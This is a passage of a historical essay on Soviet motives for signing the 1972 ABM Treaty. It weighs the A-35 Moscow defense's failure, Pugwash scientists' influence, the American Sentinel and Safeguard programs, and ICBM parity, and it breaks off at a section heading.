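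The halt in 1964 is weak evidence of doubts about the A-35. Taran was competing with the A-35 at the time, and Ostapenko recalled that the A-35 lost two years of funding because of it. In 1965 Soviet planners still intended to build all 16 complexes. The second halt fits better with the findings of the 1967 commission, but the CIA could not tell whether it was permanent. Its analysts believed that even the full system "could not have coped with a determined US attack", and they thought the Soviets might be pausing until they had something better.

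In the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), dated 31 October, American intelligence agencies still predicted that Moscow would get an improved system and that the most important areas elsewhere would get some protection. They also called missile defense potentially the most expensive single military program the Soviet Union faced. If Soviet leaders began a sizable new deployment, spending on strategic defense would probably exceed spending on strategic attack by a wide margin in the mid-1970s. The agencies believed that worry about the effect of military spending on economic growth was a major reason Soviet leaders had decided to discuss arms control.

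This was an inference, but it agrees with what Soviet leaders said and did. Kosygin told the British in 1967 that he did not want to develop missile defense because it cost so much, and the Defense Council had already cited cost when it rejected Aurora. Cost is also hard to separate from technical failure. A government may pay a great deal for a defense that works, but each additional Moscow interceptor would have added very little protection.

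By August 1970 the CIA was more willing to explain why the Soviets had scaled back. In a memorandum that Burr quotes, its analysts attributed the decision to Moscow's probable "recognition that the system could be defeated" by saturation or exhaustion. The analysts had believed this themselves for at least two years and may have assumed that Soviet officials agreed. Later accounts by Podvig and Votintsev suggest that the assumption was largely correct.

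### Does the timing fit?

| Date | Soviet technical decisions | Soviet diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | Defense Council rejects Aurora | |
| 1967 | Commission finds that no design can pick out decoys | Kosygin defends missile defense in London and at Glassboro |
| May–June 1968 | Government orders more work on a nationwide defense | Kosygin agrees to talks |
| Late 1969 – early 1970 | Review rules out a nationwide defense | Talks open, and Semenov calls missile defenses destabilizing |
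| April 1970 | | Soviet delegation shows interest in defending only the capitals |

The timing fits the change of 1969–70 very well, but it fits the decision to negotiate less well, because the government agreed to talks about a month after ordering more work on a nationwide defense. The decoy problem was also already known by then. Soviet engineers had tested decoys in 1961, and the Defense Council had taken them seriously in 1965, more than a year before Kosygin told the British that defenses might one day neutralize nuclear war. The difference by 1970 seems to be that the specialists had run out of proposals for solving the decoy problem.

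The opening Soviet position in the talks supports this reading. According to Podvig, Moscow said it would accept any of three outcomes: no limits on missile defense, partial limits, or a complete ban. He takes this as a sign that the Soviets had little interest in the subject. Moscow would hardly have offered to ban missile defenses if it had been counting on a nationwide one. But its willingness to leave them unlimited also suggests that it had not come to think them dangerous, despite what Semenov said about their being destabilizing.

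However, the A-35's technical failure was not entirely separate from McNamara's argument, because it was partly the result of the American response he had described to Kosygin. In May 1969, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* argued that Washington hardly needed more intelligence on Soviet missile defense, since it had built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger system than anyone expected. Soviet engineers could see the results of the American buildup without accepting any theory about arms races.

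### Why finish a system that did not work?

Votintsev himself asked why Moscow didn't scrap the A-35 if it was so weak, and answered that too much of it already existed. By 1971 builders had nearly finished construction at eight firing complexes, and much of the equipment was in place. The government completed those sites and canceled the rest. Even then, the military accepted the system only for trial operation and in effect sent it back to industry for improvement.

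The upgrade to the Moscow system had modest results. According to a 1985 Soviet memorandum, which Podvig translated in *Very modest expectations* (2012), the upgraded system could intercept "a single ballistic missile from some directions". Podvig thinks this probably meant a single warhead.

A defense against China would have been a more rational purpose. In June 1969 the deputy defense secretary told Kissinger that new Soviet radars were consistent with such a plan (Department of Defense, *Soviet ABM Developments*, 1969). But the layout around Moscow fits it poorly. Of the eight complexes the Soviets kept, four were northwest of the city, two northeast and two southwest. They had abandoned the southeast. Later radars could have served a defense against China, but the surviving part of the A-35 was mainly left over from a defense against the United States.

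Habit and institutional interest probably mattered too. Podvig's *Missile defense in Russia* (2017) argues that the available technology and resources drove Soviet missile defense programs more than any particular strategic need. By 1971 the Soviet Union had a new branch of troops to run the Moscow system, and designers were already working on a replacement. Russia has kept a defense around the capital ever since, and the current system dates from the Soviet period, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Moscow still relies on Soviet-era missile defense system, media report* (2026).

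The Moscow system's weaknesses do not fully explain why the Soviet Union signed a treaty. A government that knows it cannot build a nationwide defense can simply not build one, and keep the right to try again when its engineers have better ideas. By signing the ABM Treaty, Moscow gave up that right and had to change its existing plans. The first design for the A-35's replacement placed radars 300 and 600 kilometers from Moscow, well outside the 150-kilometer radius the treaty allowed. Soviet negotiators did not try to protect that design, and the engineers had to revise it after the signing. The A-35's failure made these concessions small, but Moscow still needed a reason to make them. The most obvious reason was that the treaty also restricted the Americans.

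## Did scientists persuade the Soviet leadership?

Soviet leaders had more reason to want limits on American missile defense if they believed such defenses were dangerous, an idea Kosygin rejected in 1967. Some scholars think Soviet scientists persuaded him and his colleagues over the next few years, using arguments the scientists had learned from American physicists. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for this view in *Unarmed Forces*, arguing against the many observers who consider such scientists' influence negligible.

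If he is right, American scientists persuaded Soviet ones, who took the argument to their leaders, who changed policy because of it. There is good evidence that the Americans persuaded the Soviet scientists to some extent. There is much less evidence of what the Soviet scientists told their leaders, and the claim that this changed policy is almost entirely an inference.

### The argument reaches Moscow

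The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. At the conference in Udaipur, India, which opened on 27 January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race. According to von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that year that missile defenses would fail against a determined opponent and would stimulate an arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. He credits two senior Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion program, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, the Academy of Sciences' vice president for applied physics and mathematics.

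*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's review of Evangelista's evidence, finds one well-supported change of mind. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, probably Millionshchikov, was deeply skeptical of the American argument in January 1964 but seemed more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who knew him before and after the meetings credited them with the change. Rani infers that he was unlikely to be the only one, but few records of other Soviet scientists' views survive.

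William Foster raised the subject before the scientists did. He brought it up with Dobrynin on 16 January 1964, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened.

Timerbaev recalled that Kirill Novikov, who ran the Foreign Ministry's International Organizations Division, had him collect everything Americans had said on the subject, both to Soviet officials and to Pugwash participants. Novikov wanted the Politburo to order a thorough study and a negotiating position. In late 1965 or early 1966, as he was leaving on vacation, he told Timerbaev to take the matter to Gromyko. Gromyko saw the point at once and had a note to the Central Committee drawn up. Before signing it, he crossed out the three-month deadline in Timerbaev's draft.

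"A brouhaha then erupted," Timerbaev wrote. Aleksandr Shchukin, who chaired the scientific and technical council of the Military-Industrial Commission, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times. Timerbaev considered him one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet missile defense program. Shchukin asked, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defense. Dobrynin nevertheless sounded out the Americans for the first time in March 1966.

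This is the clearest case of the scientists' conversations reaching the Soviet leadership, and their effect was modest. The conversations, together with approaches from American officials, helped Novikov get the question studied. Timerbaev may also have overstated Novikov's foresight. He wrote that Novikov knew defenses would only provoke the other side into building more missiles. As support, he said that the United States had already created missiles with MIRVs, but it did not test them until 1968.

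### Moscow, December 1967

Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the American side of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. The group met at the House of Scientists in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, six months after Glassboro. Doty said he regretted that the two sides had not kept in close contact over the previous three years, the period just after the supposed change of mind in 1964.

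The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* summarizes at length what each person said. Doty brought Ruina, Jerome Wiesner, the weapons analyst George Rathjens and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who talked mostly about Vietnam. Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet side, which included Artsimovich, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, the rocketry specialist Anatoly Blagonravov and Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet Academy's new institute for studying the United States. Shchukin also attended, but the Americans recorded him as a member of the Leningrad Electrotechnical Institute and left out his post in the Kremlin.

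The Americans had planned to ask whether the two sides could agree on limits to missile defense. Millionshchikov proposed his own agenda instead, and they accepted it. One item was "Ways of reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin."

The discussion was much less promising than this suggests. Shchukin explained at length why improving defenses was "a perfectly moral thing to do", almost the same sentiment that McNamara later attributed to Kosygin. Rathjens told him that the United States was building multiple warheads in response to Soviet missile defense. Neither Shchukin nor Blagonravov accepted this, and Blagonravov argued that engineers would go on improving missiles whatever the other side did about defense. Both men did concede that defenses could affect the *number* of missiles a country built, which mattered because McNamara's argument had been largely about numbers.

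Wiesner had an argument better suited to his audience. Soviet disarmament proposals would have let each side temporarily keep a small "umbrella" of missiles while it gave up the rest. Wiesner had once imagined an umbrella of 100 to 200 missiles, and he said that missile defense would be extremely unsettling at that level. The 64 interceptors the Soviet Union eventually deployed around Moscow could have stopped only a tiny share of the American warheads of 1967, but they could have stopped 64 of 100 single-warhead missiles. A government that wanted deep cuts therefore had its own reason to limit defenses.

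Doty pressed this point on the last day, saying that those who first developed missile defenses should have considered whether they would make any umbrella untrustworthy and so block reductions. Artsimovich, one of the two men whom von Hippel credits with helping to persuade the Soviet government, replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick defenses, and that perhaps the people who had introduced that distinction should have thought about it.

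Wiesner asked Millionshchikov whether he really wanted to discuss how to keep defenses thin. Millionshchikov said yes, but added that "our information is also too thin" to go into detail. Shchukin objected that a defense too thin to affect the balance would be a cobweb that stopped nothing.

The agenda item may have been aimed mainly at the United States. In September the Johnson administration had announced a light missile defense, mainly against China, and "thin" was the American term for it. One of Shchukin's first questions was whether that system would stay limited. Soviet scientists could have wanted to keep it from growing without accepting that their own defenses were dangerous.

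They also thought it was the Americans who had changed their minds. Millionshchikov recalled hearing Ruina argue in 1964 for a ban on defenses alone. The Soviet side had not considered the idea worth analyzing, because it was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves". He was very pleased that the Americans now wanted to discuss offensive weapons as well. Shchukin called this new and hopeful, although Washington had been offering Moscow such talks since January. Either Shchukin, one of the Soviet government's senior weapons advisers, had not heard of the offer, or he was pretending to be surprised.

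The meeting produced a list of eleven questions for further study but no recommendations. The first question was whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defense, and the third was whether each could limit itself to a second-strike capability. Millionshchikov said it was too early to put such questions to governments. He said that if he recommended them to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student and he would not know the answers. Shchukin raised the war in Vietnam as an obstacle to starting talks. Doty pointed out that the war had not stopped the two governments from negotiating about non-proliferation, and asked whether missile defense was different. After a long pause, Millionshchikov went back to the list of questions.

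There is little evidence that the leading Soviet scientists already favored limits on missile defense in 1964. They may have been more cautious than usual at the meeting, though, since several Soviet observers sat silently in the back row and Rani reports that Soviet officials attended.

### Sakharov's letter

In July 1967, a few weeks after Glassboro, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee about the American proposal that both countries forgo missile defense. His widow, Elena Bonner (1999), wrote in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* that he argued a moratorium would benefit the Soviet Union as well as the United States, though it might allow limited defenses against one or a few missiles from an "outlaw regime". He also tried to start a public discussion of the issue, but the Central Committee refused to allow it.

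Bonner had a reason to mention the exception for limited defenses, because she was writing during an American debate about amending the ABM Treaty to permit them. The phrase "outlaw regime" also sounds more like language from 1999 than from 1967. But McNamara had recommended a light defense for similar purposes, so the exception itself is plausible.

Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and three times a Hero of Socialist Labor, worked inside the closed weapons complex rather than in the Pugwash circle. As early as 1961, he sent Khrushchev a note warning that new nuclear tests would start another round of the arms race, especially in long-range missiles and missile defense. Sakharov recalled in the New York Review of Books that Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner. There Khrushchev said that he was a good scientist but should leave foreign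 policy to the specialists.

Khrushchev's reply in 1961 is a clear case of a scientist reaching a Soviet leader but failing to persuade him. The refusal of 1967 is harder to interpret, because the Central Committee could have forbidden a public debate and still taken the advice. Sakharov repeated his call for a moratorium in an essay that appeared in the West in 1968, the year Moscow agreed to talks, but Bonner acknowledged that nobody has found evidence that the essay contributed to that decision. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) reports that Soviet authorities barred Sakharov from weapons work after the essay appeared. He was no longer an insider when the SALT negotiations opened.

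### The case for the scientists' influence

Evangelista's case, as Rani summarizes it, relies mainly on access and timing. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the officials who handled arms control, and the leadership followed the scientists' activities. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defense and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the leaders learned of the dispute. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the leadership. Soviet leaders came to understand the strategic argument for such limits, and to use it in public and in private, in the same years that the scientists were advocating it.

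The most suggestive link between the scientists and the leadership is Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences. He could have heard about arms control from the Pugwash scientists, and he gave Doty's group lunch on its last day in Moscow. He later argued for relying on deterrence at an important Soviet meeting. That brings the scientists' ideas very close to the people who made the decisions, although the meeting was about offensive missiles rather than missile defense.

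Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives the American government a larger role. He calls the American arms control experts an "epistemic community", meaning a network of people with recognized expertise and a common policy goal. He argues that these experts worked out the theory of arms control at home, their government made it the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the ABM Treaty. His account does not require a secret appeal to the Politburo, because Foster, McNamara and the SALT delegation could all make the argument themselves. The sources he cites for the scientists' role are all American: the Udaipur paper and later publications by Doty, Herbert York and von Hippel.

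There is also some Soviet testimony that the scientists had influence. In September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a memorandum on fifteen years of Pugwash, an extract from which appears in slides hosted by the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP). He wrote that governments had used several Pugwash proposals in working out treaties, and he listed the ABM Treaty among six examples. His account is valuable because he wrote it within months of the treaty's signing, but he was reporting on his own movement to the Academy that sponsored it. His list also included the 1963 partial test ban, yet in December 1967 his colleague A. P. Vinogradov had complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

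Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a similar account from a group of Soviet scientists who wrote to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s. They recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defenses were futile and counterproductive. The late 1960s fits the record of the Moscow meeting better than 1964 does. The group wanted to know whether the Americans still believed their own argument, so it had an incentive to stress how persuasive the argument had been.

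### Access and influence

None of this evidence shows a scientist changing a leader's mind about missile defense. Rani acknowledges that there is very little evidence of direct appeals to the leadership, but argues that this should not count heavily against Evangelista, because Soviet policy was so secret that few records of *any* advice on arms control survive. That is fair, but it leaves Evangelista relying on the claim that nothing else can explain the decision. He considers the other Soviet motives and finds none decisive. Adler lists several, including détente, the wish to lock in parity, the American lead in technology and the money that limits would save. Even if no single motive was decisive, they could have been enough together.

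Soviet leaders would also have heard the argument against missile defense without the scientists, as Kosygin did in London in February 1967. Rani replies that Soviet scientists had reason to trust their American friends more than Soviet leaders trusted American officials, and that these friends could explain why limits served Soviet interests. Doty's group did this when it used the Soviet umbrella proposal to argue against missile defense. But a leader who heard the same point from Millionshchikov would still have had to decide whether to trust Millionshchikov's judgment over the military's.

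The scientists were badly placed to win that contest. In Moscow, Rathjens asked what the Tallinn system was for and how large the Soviet missile force would become, and nobody on the Soviet side answered. Dobrynin told Thompson after Glassboro that Soviet diplomats had the same difficulty getting answers. Shchukin, who was much better placed to know the technical facts, was arguing for missile defense. Neither Artsimovich nor Millionshchikov held a post with authority over the program.

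The American argument also had two parts. The first was that missile defenses might be futile, which Soviet engineers already understood because they knew about decoys. The second, which was new to Moscow, was that even a mediocre defense would provoke the other side. Members of the Academy probably influenced policy through the technical review of 1969–70, but they did so by judging a technology rather than by passing on a theory about arms races.

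Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. The leaders' technical advisers may all have given up on missile defense, in which case Moscow would have lost little by accepting limits, or some may still have been optimistic, in which case the scientists' warnings could have been decisive. The outcome of the review makes the first more likely, at least by 1970. The scientists may still have mattered by giving Brezhnev and Kosygin respectable reasons for an agreement they already wanted, and the support of eminent physicists would have been useful when the generals objected. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that the scientists changed the leaders' minds.

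A later case shows what better evidence would look like. In February 1987 Sakharov told a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop making cuts in nuclear weapons conditional on limits to American missile defense. Two weeks later the leadership separated medium-range missiles from the rest of its package. Gorbachev wrote that year that he had discussed the results of the forum with the Politburo before the decision. A KGB transcript of Sakharov's conversation with American scientists a few days before the forum also survives. But von Hippel points out that one of Gorbachev's advisers had sent him a memorandum the day before the Politburo met, urging the same step for other reasons.

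Historians have nothing comparable for the years before 1972. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, names the privacy of the conferences as one obstacle to research. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically examined before, found that Pugwash was historically important as a place for the two sides to communicate but had clear limits.

Explaining Shchukin's change of position would reveal the most about whether scientists persuaded the leadership. In 1966 he asked how anyone could forbid defense, and at the end of 1967 he told the Americans that defense was moral. By the early 1970s he was on the delegation negotiating its limits. He had spent three days listening to Doty's group, but his post also gave him good reason to follow the technical reviews at home. Doty's group or the reviews may have changed his mind, or he may have been following new instructions.

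## Did American missile defense and nuclear parity bring Moscow to terms?

When Kosygin and McNamara argued at Glassboro in June 1967, the United States was not building a missile defense and had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. By the time SALT opened in November 1969, the Senate had let construction of an American defense go ahead, and the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States. Either change could have made a treaty more attractive to Moscow. The bargaining explanation is that Soviet leaders accepted limits on their own defenses to stop an American one. The parity explanation is that they accepted limits because doing so would no longer leave them behind the United States.

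### From Sentinel to Safeguard

McNamara announced the Sentinel missile defense in San Francisco in September 1967, in a speech that mostly argued against such systems. He still opposed a large defense against Soviet missiles, but Johnson had overruled him. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) explains that Johnson feared the Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, which gave McNamara a reason to build a small system, intended to stop a few simple Chinese missiles.

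Ten of Sentinel's fifteen locations were major urban centers. Critics warned that the bases would become "megaton magnets", drawing Soviet warheads to nearby cities, and that the interceptors' own nuclear warheads might explode by accident. The Senate was not yet worried, and on 24 June 1968 it rejected a one-year delay in funding by 52 votes to 34, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*. Voteview also records that the Senate refused that day, by 72 votes to 12, to remove $227.3 million for Sentinel.

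Opposition grew quickly after that. In February 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, halted Sentinel, and on 14 March Nixon replaced it with Safeguard. Safeguard used much the same equipment, but Nixon moved the sites away from cities, and the first two would protect ICBM silos. The full system, with about 900 interceptors and 19 radars, would also have given the whole country a thin defense against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

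Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Kissinger told Nixon in March 1969 that some wanted to protect the silos and opposed any stronger defense of cities, because it would stimulate a costly arms race. Others saw Safeguard as a first step toward limiting the damage from a full Soviet attack, and expected to ask for more city defenses later unless arms control made them unnecessary. If Soviet planners feared that a thin American defense would grow into a thick one, part of Nixon's government did want that to happen.

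### The Senate votes of August 1969

In March, Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that the Senate would reject the new plan by 58 votes to 42. Nixon lobbied dozens of senators, while the scientists who had advised earlier presidents led the opposition.

On 6 August, the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment by Senator Margaret Chase Smith that would have stopped all work on Safeguard but allowed research on other missile defenses, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. Many accounts hold that Vice President Spiro Agnew saved Safeguard by breaking this tie. But an amendment needs a majority, so the tie had already defeated it, and Agnew's vote only made the result 50–51. A separate amendment, which would have allowed research but barred deployment, failed the same day by 49 votes to 51, according to Voteview.

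Safeguard came within one vote of defeat in the Senate, though Time expected the House to approve it much more easily. A year later the Senate voted 52–47 to keep $322.2 million for additional sites (Voteview). But by 1970, according to the National Security Archive, Congress would pay for only a few sites to defend missiles, and the administration had largely given up on defending the whole country.

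The historian James Cameron's *The Double Game* centers on this domestic politics and draws on declassified conversations between three presidents and their advisers (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). According to Booktopia's summary, Cameron argues that Kennedy and Johnson privately doubted missile defense but feared the political consequences of scrapping it, and that a sudden loss of support in 1969 forced Nixon to give up both missile defense and the American lead in offensive missiles. His argument fits the fate of nationwide defense well but the loss of the missile lead less well, because the United States had stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, before Nixon took office, and the Soviet Union had drawn level by the end of 1969.

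If Cameron is right, Washington was under pressure to settle too. That complicates the bargaining explanation, since Congress was making it harder for Nixon to build Safeguard, the system he was supposedly using to put pressure on Moscow.

### Was Safeguard a bargaining chip?

Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Jerome Wiesner recalled Nixon telling him just after the announcement, "I need the system as a bargaining chip with the Russians." Spinardi found nothing decisive in the archives but doubts that bargaining was Nixon's only purpose. Nixon kept pressing for population defense, the part of Safeguard that Congress liked least. If he had only wanted something to trade, he would have had little reason to make the system harder to get through Congress.

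Safeguard, the American bargaining chip, was a poor weapon. One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 American ICBMs from an all-out Soviet attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military purpose. The designers had planned for a few Chinese missiles, and each site relied on a single large radar to direct its interceptors, so an attacker could disable the site by destroying that radar.

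Safeguard's effect on bargaining depended on how it looked from Moscow. The Americans led in radar. American radars steered their beams electronically, so they could follow many targets at once, which the A-35's tracking radars could not. Soviet engineers had failed to solve the problem of decoys, but Soviet leaders could not count on the Americans failing too. They also had to consider the cost of an arms race. In October 1968 American intelligence agencies expected competition for resources to intensify both within the Soviet armed forces and between military and civilian programs, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

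There is some direct evidence that Moscow took the American program seriously. Burr notes that Soviet delegates expressed concern about Safeguard in the first round of SALT. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) reports that in 1969 the Soviets began testing two new versions of their most numerous ICBM, the SS-11, both apparently meant to help penetrate missile defenses. One carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately. Missiles take years to develop, so Soviet engineers were probably responding to Sentinel, or even to the earlier Nike-X program, rather than to Safeguard.

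These tests support McNamara's prediction that Moscow would respond to an American defense with better offensive weapons. They also weaken the claim that Safeguard forced Moscow to negotiate, because the Soviets were already preparing to overcome it. American officials were not sure they would win a race in missile defense. Briefing notes from May 1972, published by the National Security Archive, warned that such a race might lack political support at home and that the Soviets could offset Safeguard by deploying more missiles of both kinds.

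Kenneth Rush, the deputy defense secretary, called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreements when he visited the North Dakota site in September 1972, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. He had good reason to defend an expensive system that the treaty had just cut to a fraction of its planned size.

### How the Soviet force caught up

The year-end figures below come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran. The Soviet figures are less certain, because Moscow published almost nothing about its forces. The warhead columns are totals for ICBMs and submarine missiles.

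| End of year | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | American missile warheads | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 1,700 | 773 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 1,700 | 1,029 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 1,700 | 1,247 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 1,900 | 1,648 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 3,108 | 1,873 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 4,028 | 2,005 |

The Soviets built ICBMs faster than Washington had expected. During 1970 their force passed the highest number that American analysts, in December 1966, had forecast for mid-1971.

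Parity changed what Moscow would lose by making a deal. A freeze on missiles in 1967 would have preserved the American lead. By the end of 1969, a freeze would have left the two sides equal in ICBMs, and a later one would have preserved a Soviet lead.

In missile warheads, however, the Soviets came closest to parity in 1970, when the Americans still had about 15 percent more. MIRVs then widened the gap again, and by the end of 1972 the Americans had twice as many. Bombers added to the American lead, with 3,573 weapons on American bombers that year and 568 on Soviet ones. The two governments therefore signed the ABM Treaty while the gap in warheads was growing.

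Soviet leaders seem to have felt equal to the United States anyway. In October 1972 the CIA called parity "essentially a state of mind" and judged, partly from Soviet statements during SALT, that Soviet leaders believed they had generally achieved it. The 1972 offensive agreement froze missile launchers, which were easy to count and compare.

Moscow may not have originally sought equality. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1968) concluded that the Soviets wanted to narrow and eventually overcome the American lead. American analysts had argued about this for years. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, most were inclined to think the Soviets wanted supremacy in every kind of strategic weapon, while the Board of National Estimates doubted that they could hope for a decisive advantage. The Soviets kept building after they drew level. Four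 days before the signing, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972) counted 1,527 operational ICBM launchers and 91 under construction, about 50 percent more in total than the Americans had.

#### Did parity make a ban more useful?

A larger Soviet force made a thin American defense less dangerous, so parity should have reduced Moscow's need for a treaty. The Pentagon estimated in late 1969 that the full Safeguard system could absorb about 100 warheads in defense of the population. If an American first strike had destroyed 80 percent of the Soviet missile warheads in 1967, about 155 would have survived, and 55 of those would have got past such a defense. By 1970, the same strike would have left about 330, of which 230 would have got through. The Soviet Union had largely offset the thin defense by building more missiles before the Americans could finish it.

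If Safeguard had grown enough to stop 300 warheads, only 30 of the 330 surviving in 1970 would have got through, and Moscow would have had to expand its force again to restore its ability to retaliate. A treaty that kept American defenses small would protect what the Soviet Union had just spent years building. The possible growth of American defenses therefore explains Moscow's interest in limits better than parity does, although parity explains why it could accept them.

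### Which came first?

The Soviets showed interest in talks before either American deployment. Dobrynin first sounded out the Americans in March 1966, and Kosygin agreed to continue the exchange of views in February 1967, when the United States had not yet decided to build a missile defense.

Sentinel could have influenced the firmer Soviet decision of June 1968, which came nine months after McNamara's speech. But Kosygin had already written encouragingly to Johnson on 21 June, before the Senate voted on Sentinel on 24 June and Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet on 27 June that Moscow was ready to talk. So the votes can at most have removed a reason for Moscow to wait and see whether Congress would stop Sentinel.

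Safeguard came too late to explain Moscow's decision to talk. In August 1968, seven months before Nixon announced Safeguard, Kosygin proposed a date for the delegations to start work.

Full parity also came later than that decision. On the day the two governments announced the talks, the ABC correspondent Downs (1968) argued in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* that the Soviet general staff would never have approved negotiations unless it felt able to negotiate from strength. He also reported unofficial estimates in Washington that the Soviets had equaled or overtaken the Americans in ICBMs. The Soviets actually had between 701 and 909, and would not draw level for another year and a half.

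The parity explanation could still hold if Soviet leaders were looking ahead. They knew their own construction schedule, and even an American government paper published by the National Security Archive predicted that the two sides would be equal in ICBM launchers within a year, so they could reasonably expect to catch up before they had to sign anything. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and the change of American president happened to give them more than a year of extra time.

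Timing is less helpful for explaining the later change in the Soviet position on missile defense, because three possible causes came close together. The Senate let Safeguard proceed in August 1969, the Soviet Union matched the United States in ICBMs that December, and Soviet specialists concluded that winter that they could not build a nationwide defense. The position had changed by April 1970, and it is unclear from the dates alone which cause mattered most.

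### Why not wait for Congress?

Soviet officials knew that Safeguard was in political trouble in the United States. Tigay found that they repeatedly raised American opposition to missile defense during the negotiations and used American newspapers to support their points. They could have made no concessions and waited for Congress to stop Safeguard.

Congress did eventually close Safeguard. In October 1975, within days of the Grand Forks site becoming fully operational, the House voted to deactivate it, and the Army withdrew it from service the following February. But the treaty had helped bring this about. Spinardi points out that even committed supporters found the expense hard to justify once the site could not become part of a larger system. The closure therefore doesn't show that Congress would have stopped Safeguard without a treaty.

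In 1970 Moscow had no guarantee of that result. Nixon had won the important votes, though narrowly, and a later Congress might have been more generous. A treaty would also bind future American governments that wanted a stronger defense, unless they were willing to withdraw openly.

Moscow also wanted recognition as an equal, which the defeat of Safeguard in Congress could not have provided. Soviet officials stressed equality above all else, according to Tigay, and Soviet newspapers praised the treaty for it after the signing. State-controlled newspapers are weak evidence of private motives, but the Soviet delegation's behavior was consistent with what they printed. In March 1971, Nixon offered terms that allowed four American sites and one Soviet site. Burr explains that Nixon hoped the offer would make Moscow worry about Safeguard growing into a nationwide defense, but the Soviets held out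 for equal terms.

If Safeguard had frightened Moscow as much as Nixon hoped, the Americans should have got better terms on missile defense. They did better on offensive weapons. In May 1971 Moscow agreed to negotiate a freeze on offensive missiles alongside the missile defense treaty it wanted. This is the best evidence for the bargaining explanation, because Moscow conceded something to limit American defenses. It probably gave up little, though. By October 1972 the CIA believed that the large Soviet programs to deploy more ICBMs had "run their course", and that Moscow was turning to better missiles and stronger silos, which the freeze largely allowed.

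### How the two causes worked together

Parity or Safeguard alone might not have been enough to bring Moscow to an agreement. If the Soviet Union had reached parity but the Americans had not been building a defense, Moscow could have quietly scaled back its own missile defense plans without promising anything. If the Americans had been building a defense but still had twice as many ICBMs, an agreement that also froze missiles would have locked in the inferiority that Soviet leaders had spent the 1960s trying to escape. By 1970 Moscow had something to gain from limiting the Americans and less to fear from limits on itself. It also had less to give up, because the A-35 had performed poorly.

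Soviet memoirs offer only partial evidence. Timerbaev's view that the American lead made Moscow insist on discussing offensive weapons supports the parity explanation. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), in *The Big Five*, write as participants in Soviet arms control decisions from 1969 onward. They were well placed to observe how Moscow formed its position at SALT, but they are less direct witnesses to the June 1968 decision to hold talks at all.

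The instructions that Soviet leaders gave Semenov before the first two rounds of SALT would be better evidence. If the leaders emphasized how far Safeguard might expand, that would support the bargaining explanation. If they set a number of missiles that the Soviet Union had to reach before accepting a freeze, that would suggest parity was more important. Soviet papers from February and early March 1969 would be especially useful, because Laird had halted Sentinel and Nixon had not yet announced Safeguard. If Soviet leaders wanted talks mainly to stop an American defense, their interest should have weakened during those weeks.

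## Did Soviet leaders accept the American theory or only the treaty?

Weak engineering, a rival American program and approaching parity could have led Moscow to sign the ABM Treaty even if no Soviet leader had come to agree with McNamara. A government can believe that its rival's missile defense is dangerous simply because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. To accept McNamara's theory, Soviet leaders also had to believe that their own defense would make them less safe, because the Americans would answer it with more missiles, and that they should want the United States to keep a secure ability to retaliate. Kosygin did not accept this in 1967, and the question is whether his colleagues or successors ever did.

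### The claim that the argument got through

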